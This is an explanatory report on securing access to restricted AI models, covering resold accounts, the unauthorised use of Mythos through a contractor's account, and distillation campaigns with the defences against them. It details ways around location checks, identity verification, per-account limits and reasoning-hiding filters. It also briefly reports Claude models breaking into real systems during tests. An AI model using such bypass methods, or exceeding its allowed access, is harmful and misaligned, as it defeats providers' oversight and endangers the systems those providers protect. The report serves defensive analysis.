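A provider can tie a key to a network by accepting it only from listed addresses. It can tie a credential to a device by having a chip in the customer's computer sign each request, so a copied file is useless elsewhere. An intruder can get around either measure by sending requests from inside the customer's systems. A reseller can get around the address list more easily, because the account's owner can add the relay's server to it. Weaker location checks, such as accepting traffic only from certain countries, fail against residential proxies.

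Such ties also have to be hard to bypass. According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure was supposed to deliver content made with a customer's key only to the address that customer had specified, but Storm-2139's tools bypassed this restriction and sent the content to the people using the tools.

Spending caps do not keep thieves out, but they limit the possible loss to a known amount. A thief who has a key for three and a half days could spend $161,000 at Sysdig's first worst-case rate, but only $3,500 under a cap of $1,000 a day. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that the relay market had made him even more cautious about putting his own AI applications online, because abuse could leave him with large bills. A cap would protect someone in his position, but the application would shut down for honest visitors too once a thief had used up the day's allowance.

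A usage cap is less helpful for a restricted model, because an intruder may need only one answer about a software flaw or a few verdicts from a detector. A cap low enough to prevent that would make the account useless to its owner.

Secret scanning means searching published code for strings that look like keys, so that the owner or provider can cancel them. Many providers begin their keys with a fixed series of characters to make them easy to recognise. Thieves scan the same code, so preventing misuse depends on who finds the key first and how quickly the provider acts. Automatic cancellation is fastest, but it can break a customer's working service without warning. Scanning could have found the keys that Storm-2139 took from public sources, but it does not detect keys stolen from a private server or an infected laptop.

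### Verified accounts for sale

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users of its ordinary service for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It requires the check only for certain uses or after a warning sign. Phone numbers and billing addresses are easy to buy, but a face that matches the ID should be harder to obtain.

Qian describes two ways around identity verification. One is forgery, since AI tools can now produce realistic identity documents and imitate a live face. In the other, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit people to complete the verification, and the account then passes to a reseller. Qian's evidence for this recruitment is informal conversations and desk research, so its scale is uncertain. Worldcoin, a project that gave people digital identities in exchange for iris scans, is a better-documented precedent. Dealers sold scans from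 Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each.

Identity checks work best when the provider also notices misuse quickly. Suppose a verified identity costs a reseller $30. If the account carries $3,000 of use before the provider closes it, the check adds 1 percent to the reseller's costs. If the provider closes it after $60 of use, the check adds 50 percent, which would make a heavily discounted business unprofitable. Without identity checks, closing accounts achieves little, because the reseller can open more for almost nothing.

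Resellers have adapted to closures. Qian writes that a replacement relay can be running within hours, because mostly separate businesses supply the accounts, run the relays and sell access. A ban on one leaves the others intact. Okta, a company that makes sign-in software, found that some sellers of AI accounts offer customer support to buyers whose accounts the provider has shut down.

Some of the accounts on sale are genuine. Lenhard (2026), in *Who Are the Token Brokers?*, describes brokers who buy unused AI credits from startups and resell them. Startup founders had forwarded him unsolicited offers, one for access at 40 to 50 percent below the official price. He wrote to a broker who claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day. The broker supplied an address to send requests to, kept the keys, and billed after use. A startup that sells its credits this way is a real company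 with staff and a legitimate reason to have opened the account, so an identity check would correctly approve it without revealing anything about the buyer.

Applicants for restricted models must provide more than a selfie, such as a business registration or public credit for finding a vulnerability. These credentials take longer to fabricate, and few people who hold them are available to recruit. Verified accounts for restricted models should therefore be scarcer and more expensive than those for ordinary models. This also makes each account more valuable to a thief, and the checks cannot prevent an approved person, such as a contractor, from giving someone else access.

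Honest users bear much of the burden of these measures. Replacing keys every week adds work for a firm's engineers, and an approved list of addresses is awkward for staff who travel. Identity checks require people to submit a passport and a photo of their face to use a programming tool. They exclude people who have no suitable document and delay those whose document the system fails to read. Large companies can assign someone to deal with these demands, while an independent researcher has to do it alone.

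The people whose faces resellers use may be harmed the most. Qian points out that a dealer can resell the same images for opening bank accounts or making deepfakes, leaving the person pictured to face the legal consequences. Someone who accepted a small payment for a selfie might also be refused an account of her own because a provider has already banned one in her name.

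## A restricted model reached through a contractor's account

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to organisations it had chosen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later, reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since that day. The group reportedly got in through the account of a contractor that tested models for Anthropic, so vetting customers more carefully would not have kept the group out.

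### What the model could do and who received it

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's programme for letting defenders use Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. In one demonstration, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic wrote that the model had found and combined the flaws on its own.

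Other organisations' results also suggest that the model is formidable, which matters because Anthropic had an interest in making it sound so. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Mozilla used the preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested a newer version of the preview on two simulated networks. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed one network in six out of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three out of ten.

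The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. They and the 40 or so other members could use the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

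Even when only a few organisations have access to a model, many people may be able to use it. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the first members probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". At the 0.1 percent risk per person assumed earlier for model weights, the chance of at least one leak among 2,000 people would be about 86 percent.

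### What is known about the April access

Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). One member of the forum worked for the contractor, and the group used that member's credentials. The group then guessed where the model was, with help from data stolen from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train and test AI models.

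| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| There was a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and Anthropic was investigating it | Anthropic |
| Nothing indicated that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems | Anthropic, in its first statement |
| The group used Mythos | Bloomberg's source, with documents, screenshots and a demonstration |
| Access began on 7 April, with a contractor's credentials and Mercor data | Bloomberg's source |
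| The group avoided cybersecurity work | Bloomberg's source |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source |

Anthropic's statement did not confirm that anyone had used the model without permission. The live demonstration is strong evidence that somebody had, but it gives little information about how the group got in or what it had done earlier. The claim that the use was harmless came from someone with a reason to play the matter down.

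Later accounts differ on how the users got in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed a web address, while a security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* understood that they had only changed a model name. Both could describe the same event, because a program's request usually includes the name of the model. In Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the worker got into the protected environment and then gave colleagues access, so the others would be fellow employees and not just people from a forum.

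The timing is also in dispute. Doyle (2026) wrote in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model* that the group had tried many times since the model's debut before it succeeded. This fits Bloomberg's account only if the group made every attempt on the first day.

Tom's Hardware reports that attackers allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor after someone compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used. Mercor handles data from AI developers, so a theft from it could expose information about their systems. But knowing how Anthropic named its models would have been useless without a credential that the server accepted, and the group reportedly already had one. The article's conclusion that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor" therefore goes too far.

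Anthropic does not appear to have published the findings of its investigation. More than a month after Bloomberg's report, Harris (2026), in *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group*, was still separating established facts from unverified claims. When Anthropic admitted more organisations in June, each had to meet security requirements first, but Anthropic did not link this rule to the April incident. The rule applied to new partners, whereas the group had reportedly got in through a vendor.

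### Why a hidden address does not restrict access

Before answering a request, a server should check whose credential the request carries (authentication) and whether that person may use the requested model (authorisation). If the server skips the second check, anyone with a valid account can use any model whose name they know.

Model names make poor secrets because companies choose them to follow a pattern. Suppose a developer builds each name from one of five product names, ten version labels and 20 dates. That gives 1,000 combinations, few enough for a simple script to try them all. A long random name would be almost impossible to guess, but everyone who works with the model would still need it, and copies would end up in their programs, manuals and logs. The provider also couldn't take the name back from one person, as it can with access by cancelling that person's key.

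A public OpenAI help page lists the exact names of the company's restricted models, including gpt-6-cyber. The names alone are of almost no use to an outsider, because an organisation needs approval to use that model, and its requests must carry a key from a project that the organisation's owner has enabled.

It is unclear whether the environment in the Mythos case lacked an authorisation check. The contractor's account may have had permission to evaluate the model, in which case any check would have allowed the access. But an evaluator with permission would normally have known the model's name, so the need to guess it suggests that the account was not supposed to use the model.

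### What monitoring could have seen

Anthropic has not described how it monitored the vendor's environment, so what it could have noticed can only be inferred. Searching prompts for signs of hacking would have found little, since the group reportedly kept to simple tasks such as creating websites. Counting queries might not have helped either, because evaluating a model can take thousands of test prompts, and a handful of people making websites would add few more.

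The content monitor may still have limited the harm. According to Bloomberg's source, the group avoided offensive work because it wanted to escape detection. If so, the monitor deterred the most dangerous use of the model without raising an alarm. It would do less to deter an intruder who wanted one exploit and did not mind losing the account.

Checking who was using the environment looks more promising. Anthropic could have compared the accounts that used Mythos with a list of the people assigned to test it. That would have revealed a contractor's account that was not on the list at its first request, even if the prompt was harmless. The use of one person's credentials from several homes at once would also have been suspicious, unless the group sent everything through the contractor's own computer.

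Failed guesses may also have left a trail. If Doyle is right that the group made many attempts, the logs should show a run of failed requests before the first success. Those requests would be suspicious, because an evaluator who knows the right name has little reason to request models that do not exist. A provider can make guessing riskier by setting up a plausible model name as a decoy, giving it to nobody, and investigating every request for it.

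Such checks should raise fewer false alarms than a search for suspicious prompts, because few people have a reason to use a test environment. But the checks depend on an accurate list. A contractor that moves staff between projects every week may not keep one, and the monitor would then flag people who are doing their jobs.

No check is publicly known to have caught the group, which reportedly had access for two weeks and still had it when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the problem from outside the company.

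### Suppliers and partners

Jeff Brown, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), called the incident "supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume". Companies have long known that intruders may find it easier to get in through a supplier. This risk is particularly difficult for AI developers because outside evaluators need to test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards removed.

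In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases, none involving a stolen account, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber safeguards had been deliberately left off for the tests, and a configuration mistake in a third party's test environment gave the models access to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' behaviour.

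A restricted access system is at most as secure as the weakest supplier, partner or contractor with access, and usually less secure, because each one adds risk. Suppose 50 partners each have an independent 1 percent chance of leaking access in a year, and one careless supplier has a 20 percent chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 52 percent. Removing the supplier lowers it to 39 percent, which is nearly as good as halving the risk at all 50 partners, and probably much cheaper.

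Vetted partners can also cause concern. In June 2026 the US administration was worried about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access to Mythos, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, a member of Congress. When a provider admits organisations in many countries, one government may object to a partner that another considers essential.

### How the current programmes vet and monitor users

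Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers in October 2026 and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest tier (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). OpenAI's equivalent, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Blue and Red |
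| Individuals | Can apply for Defense Access | Can apply for Blue, with an identity check and a physical security key |
| What an approval covers | One customer account, identified by number | An individual's account, or chosen projects and users within an organisation |
| Records of use | Mythos prompts and answers kept for 30 days by default | Extra safety processing for GPT-6 Cyber if the project keeps no data |
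| Remaining limits | Clearly malicious work stays blocked | OpenAI may block, slow or reroute risky requests |

The approval in one Anthropic email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), covers a single organisation ID, and teams with several must apply separately for each. This stops an approval from spreading to accounts that Anthropic has not examined, but it does not show who is using the approved account. Some uses remain blocked even after approval, including ransomware development and mass data theft, according to Cycode, a security company that joined the programme.

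OpenAI asks individual applicants for government identification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical key to sign in. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password is not enough. Someone who turns off the required account security can lose their approval and has to repeat the identity check. But organisations follow a separate process, so these requirements might not cover an employee like the Mythos contractor.

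Members of Anthropic's scheme accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). The monitoring is awkward for security firms whose contracts forbid them to leave client data with a supplier. In September Anthropic introduced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated monitoring with a promise to retain no data, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (2026). The customer stores the prompts and answers on its own systems, where the monitoring also runs.

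Until that system is available, some customers who already have a no-retention agreement can keep that agreement for the newest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Records stored with the customer would at least help investigators work out what an intruder had learned, but an intruder who controlled the customer's systems might be able to alter or delete them.

OpenAI's contract requires a customer to cover OpenAI's liability, without the usual cap, if an approved credential is used in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages. OpenAI can also impose new conditions on the customer or take legal action. These terms give a large company good reason to supervise its contractors. They deter a small firm less, because it could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a serious attack.

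Vetting can also fail without an impostor. OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. Account holders had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not explain the fault, so it is unclear whether anyone unsuitable had gained access. Some legitimate users presumably lost access in the middle of their work.

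### Defenders left outside

Organisations privately lobbied Anthropic for access for two months after the April announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios argued that Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which security firms can compete. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the forum group got access to Mythos before the US government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.

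Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. By June it had admitted about 200 organisations, or at most 0.2 percent of that number. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a confidentiality agreement at first stopped Glasswing partners from sharing the vulnerabilities they found with outsiders, and critics said this left smaller companies without timely protection. Anthropic later allowed partners to share their findings.

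More than 100 security experts also objected when the US export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, asking the government to lift the order, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, restricting Mythos hinders attackers less, because they can use other models, but defenders without access also lose less. The case for restriction is strongest while one model is well ahead of the rest, but defenders without access also lose the most then.

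Some defenders can now get the model's findings without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. Like the client of a deepfake specialist who returns a finding, the customer has much less control over what the model does. The arrangement works best for private code that only its owner can submit. Anyone can download open-source code, so a list of its flaws could be as useful to an attacker as to its maintainers.

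## Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is ordinary practice when the owner permits it. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this, then accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission.

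The training method is identical in both cases, so a provider has to judge who is asking and how they plan to use the answers. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in November 2026, forbid customers from using its models to build substitutes for them. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the ban covers writing training data or tasks, grading or ranking answers, and selecting data. It applies even to people who do this work for others and never train a model themselves.

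### How answers teach another model

Researchers use "teacher" for the model that supplies the answers and "student" for the model that learns from them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. The copier collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, saves each prompt with its answer, and trains the student on the pairs.

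The training works one token at a time. At each position in a saved answer, the student calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. The training program looks up the probability the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote, and adds up a penalty over the whole answer:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and yₜ is the token at position t. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 10 percent, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with only 0.1 at 90 percent. The program changes the student's parameters slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next batch of answers.

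The student uses the same parameters for every prompt, so adjusting them to make the teacher's answers more likely on thousands of problems also tends to help on similar problems outside the training data. The student learns more when the answers include the teacher's written reasoning, which shows how to break a problem into steps, than when they give only the result. The teacher's token probabilities would be more informative still, because they show which other tokens the teacher might have produced. Many providers used to return these probabilities but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

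A copier can also use the teacher for reinforcement learning, without imitating its prose. The copier's model attempts tasks, and the training program rewards the good attempts. The teacher can write the tasks or grade the attempts. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, one of the three laboratories, used Claude as a grader. A copier who uses the teacher for grading needs only a score from each exchange, and the requests look much like those a schoolteacher or a software tester might send.

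### What the student does not learn

Distillation of this kind does not reproduce the teacher's weights, and the student is usually best at the kinds of task the copier asked about.

Copying a model through its answers also tends to lose the original's safeguards. Some of these are separate programs on the provider's servers that filter requests and answers, and training on answers cannot copy them. The model's own tendency to refuse dangerous requests could carry over in principle, but the copier chooses the prompts and can delete any refusals from the training data. Anthropic considers models built this way "unlikely to retain those safeguards". The copier could add its own safeguards, however, so their absence is partly the copier's choice.

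*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gives some support to the idea that student models pick up a teacher's abilities more easily than its refusals. The researchers trained teacher models on questions from standard tests, then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated prompts. Every student did better on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, even those trained only on number sequences the teacher had written. The researchers also planted backdoors, hidden triggers that made a teacher refuse. Students picked these up only weakly from text, and considerably better when they could learn from the teacher's token scores. A planted trigger differs from ordinary safety training, so the result is suggestive at most.

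### The campaigns that companies disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not define "exchange", but it presumably means a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The main targets were Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning and using software tools. Using the accounts this way broke Anthropic's regional rules and its ban on copying.

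Later accusations involved more companies and more exchanges. In September Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). An earlier allegation against Alibaba had cited 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. The September allegation cited more than five times as many, 151 million between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The two counts may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

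On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a different sort of campaign, an attempt to obtain protected reasoning. This is the record a model keeps while it works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. The operators used ordinary requests, beginning in the first week of July, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 such requests, including failed attempts.

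Google has also reported a campaign in which somebody sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

The US government has endorsed the accusation in general terms. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. According to 日本時事新聞, the agencies warned that six Chinese AI companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale.

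None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly or answered reporters' questions when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. So nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from the companies that say they were copied, though the laboratories' silence is not an admission.

### Why a limit on each account fails

Dividing exchanges by accounts gives surprisingly small numbers.

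| Activity | Exchanges or requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, earlier allegation | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Attempts to obtain OpenAI's protected reasoning, 24–25 July 2026 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | At most 4 |

Anthropic does not say how long the February campaigns lasted. If they took two months, an average account sent about 11 requests a day. That rate is ordinary for someone who uses a coding assistant, and four requests in two days would not stand out anywhere.

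A copier can get around a limit on each account by spreading requests across many accounts. If the provider had allowed each account 100 requests a day, the 24,000 accounts could have sent 2.4 million a day and finished all 16 million within a week. To make the campaign last a year, the provider would have needed a limit of about two requests a day per account, and few honest customers would pay for that. Even then, the copier could have opened more accounts.

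The number of exchanges per account varied widely between laboratories, though. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or between 3,400 and 34,000 per account. Together, the other two laboratories averaged about 570. A strict limit would therefore have hindered Moonshot much more than MiniMax. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That is more than the average February account sent in its entire campaign, and a simple count might well have flagged it.

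The accounts also carried traffic unrelated to copying. The laboratories bought access through relay services, and one relay network, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed their requests with those of other customers. An account could therefore have sent more requests than its share of the 16 million suggests, and most of them could have been innocent.

Bulk copying is harder when a restricted model has few approved accounts. Someone who hijacked ten of them would need 1.6 million exchanges from each to collect 16 million, and almost any usage limit would stop that. Vetting is therefore a better defence against bulk copying than against a thief who wants one answer. But a copier may be able to learn much of a restricted ability from the closest public model.

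### How the companies linked the accounts

To find a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, a provider has to look for what the accounts have in common. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic also compared network addresses and metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request. In some cases it checked its findings with other companies that had seen the same activity on their platforms.

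Repeated prompts also linked the accounts. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all concentrated on the same narrow ability.

It is easier to link accounts to each other than to identify who is behind them. Shared payment cards and coordinated timing suggest a single operator, but that operator may be a relay service with many customers, so naming a laboratory requires evidence about the customer. Anthropic claims "high confidence" in all three of its February attributions, although the evidence it describes differs from case to case.

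| Laboratory | Evidence that Anthropic describes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Metadata that led to specific researchers at the company | Whether the company directed them, though the coordinated accounts suggest organised work |
| Moonshot | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff | How close the match was, and how many of the accounts it covered |
| MiniMax | Metadata, shared infrastructure and timing that fitted its public product plans | How much of the traffic came from other customers of the same relays |

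The case against MiniMax looks the strongest, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training and could compare the traffic with what the company did next. Anthropic also says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A relay's ordinary customers would also want to try the new model, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic has not published the underlying records for any of the three, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

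OpenAI attributes the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. This is also the company's own judgement, and it names no culprit for the rest of the activity. Just Security, a law and policy publication, writes that OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. The publication treats this as corroboration of Anthropic's account of DeepSeek's conduct. OpenAI's support carries some weight because the company has its own logs, but, like Anthropic, it competes with DeepSeek.

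Once a provider has linked a group of accounts, it can close them together. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI closes between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and shares what it learns with other AI companies. It is uncertain how much this delays a copier. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

Linking accounts also misses a copier who gets answers from someone else. ClawBeat lists several ways of doing this that Anthropic described in September. Some laboratories silently forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, or fed it conversations between those customers and their own models. These prompts come from real users, so they may lack the repetitive structure that exposed the earlier campaigns. Laboratories also bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, which involves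 sending no requests to the provider.

### Withholding the reasoning

If a provider cannot keep copiers out, it can try to give them less to learn from. The most common method is to hide the model's reasoning and show a summary. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, and in late 2026 both reported large improvements in stopping people from extracting the hidden reasoning, though their figures measure different things.

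Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The figure covers only extraction that Anthropic knows about on its own infrastructure, so it would also improve if a copier moved to another cloud platform or began buying transcripts.

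A 90 percent reduction in the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would still leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all the campaigns disclosed in February combined. A 99 percent reduction would leave 1.5 million.

OpenAI's figures come from a laboratory test described in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which it published on 20 November. Six AI models played the attacker. They saw only what an outside user would see and could change their approach based on the target's answers.

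| What the attacker tried to obtain | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier answer | 54.0 percent succeeded | 0.2 percent succeeded |
| Reasoning behind the current answer | 22.9 percent succeeded | 0.9 percent succeeded |

At the success rates in the first row, 16,000 real attempts would have produced about 8,600 successes against the original defences and 32 against the new ones. People with money and time may do better than the six models did. The model and the defences also both changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

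Both companies combine several defences. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check the models' inputs and outputs, including instructions sent to other software, which could otherwise leak the reasoning. OpenAI recommends that other developers do the same, record every successful attack so that they can repeat it against each update, and agree with their partners on when to close an account.

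Some honest developers' requests are blocked too. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate at under 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. For a program that sends 10,000 requests a day, that would mean up to ten wrongly blocked, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. The errors are probably not spread evenly, so a developer whose work resembles extraction could have many more blocked. OpenAI's 0.2 percent is hard to judge because its document gives no false-alarm rate, and a filter that blocked every request would score zero.

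OpenAI's new models also discard their earlier reasoning if a developer's program changes a previous part of the conversation. Many programs make such changes for good reasons, such as replacing old messages with a summary to save money. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and may produce a worse answer. Developers can avoid this by only adding to the conversation or by using OpenAI's tool for shortening it, but they may have to redesign their software first.

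O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent works unsupervised, its reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and someone reading it can intervene before the agent does damage. O'Shei concedes that the reasoning is not always reliable. A summary preserves some of this warning, but the provider decides what it includes.

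### How much the hidden part matters

Hiding the reasoning is worth these drawbacks only if it makes a copy much worse. To test this, OpenAI had a teacher model of GPT-6 Astra's class do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two copies of the same student model on the records, one with the summaries that customers see and the other with the full reasoning, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity tests at the highest reasoning limit, about 520,000 tokens. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components.

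| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 percent | 20.3 percent |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 percent | 36.0 percent |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 percent | 13.3 percent |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 percent | 38.4 percent |

Access to the teacher's full reasoning improved the student's results on both tests. This is troubling for restricted models because the teacher's work was defensive and authorised, yet the student that saw more of it became better at attacking. A provider that restricts its hacking model but lets its public model's reasoning leak may be exposing some of what it meant to restrict.

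The advantage was not consistent. After reinforcement learning, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, 18.0 percent to 13.6 percent. Reinforcement learning also raised that student's score on SEC-bench Pro from 1.5 to 30.6 percent, so hiding the reasoning left a copier with a weaker but still usable starting point. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

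Academic researchers are more pessimistic. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of these defences stop too early, because a real copier would keep training the student. Some defences that looked effective straight after distillation failed once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. Simple attacks, using data anyone can get from current APIs, improved the student's reasoning as much as sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden record. The researchers conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

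Summaries may well reveal that much. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on summaries from leading commercial models and found that the students still gained meaningful ability. OpenAI's results and the academic ones involve different students and tasks, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Together they suggest that hiding the reasoning makes a good copy harder to produce, but less so if the copier can train it further.

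### Answers that are deliberately hard to learn from

The provider can also alter its model's answers so that they remain useful to read but become bad training material. In antidistillation sampling, the best-known version, the provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the one a copier would train. As the provider's model generates an answer, the method estimates which next tokens would make the stand-in learn worse and makes the provider's model slightly more likely to produce them.

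The defence makes answers worse for every user. In the original tests on school mathematics problems, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy by 20 percent lowered the student's by about 40 percent. Few companies would sell a model after making it a fifth less accurate, and a copier can recover some of the student's lost accuracy. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages. When Libon and colleagues deleted the repetitions before training, the student's accuracy rose significantly, with no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defence worked.

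In Allouah and colleagues' mathematical model, v is how much training on an answer would improve the student at the task. The provider's best policy is to multiply the probability of each answer by e^(−λv), so that it gives the most instructive answers less often. λ depends on how far the provider is willing to depart from the model's normal behaviour. The copier's best response is to give each answer it receives a training weight proportional to e^(ηv), where η sets how selective the copier is. When η is 1, an answer with a v of 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of an answer with a v of 0.

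In their tests against the best existing defences, students that weighted the answers in this way reached accuracy roughly 50 percent higher than students that treated all answers alike, and the copier did not have to send any extra queries. They also proposed a faster defence that compares the teacher's choices with those of a small student. Answers took about 1.6 times as long as normal to produce, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. They concluded that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

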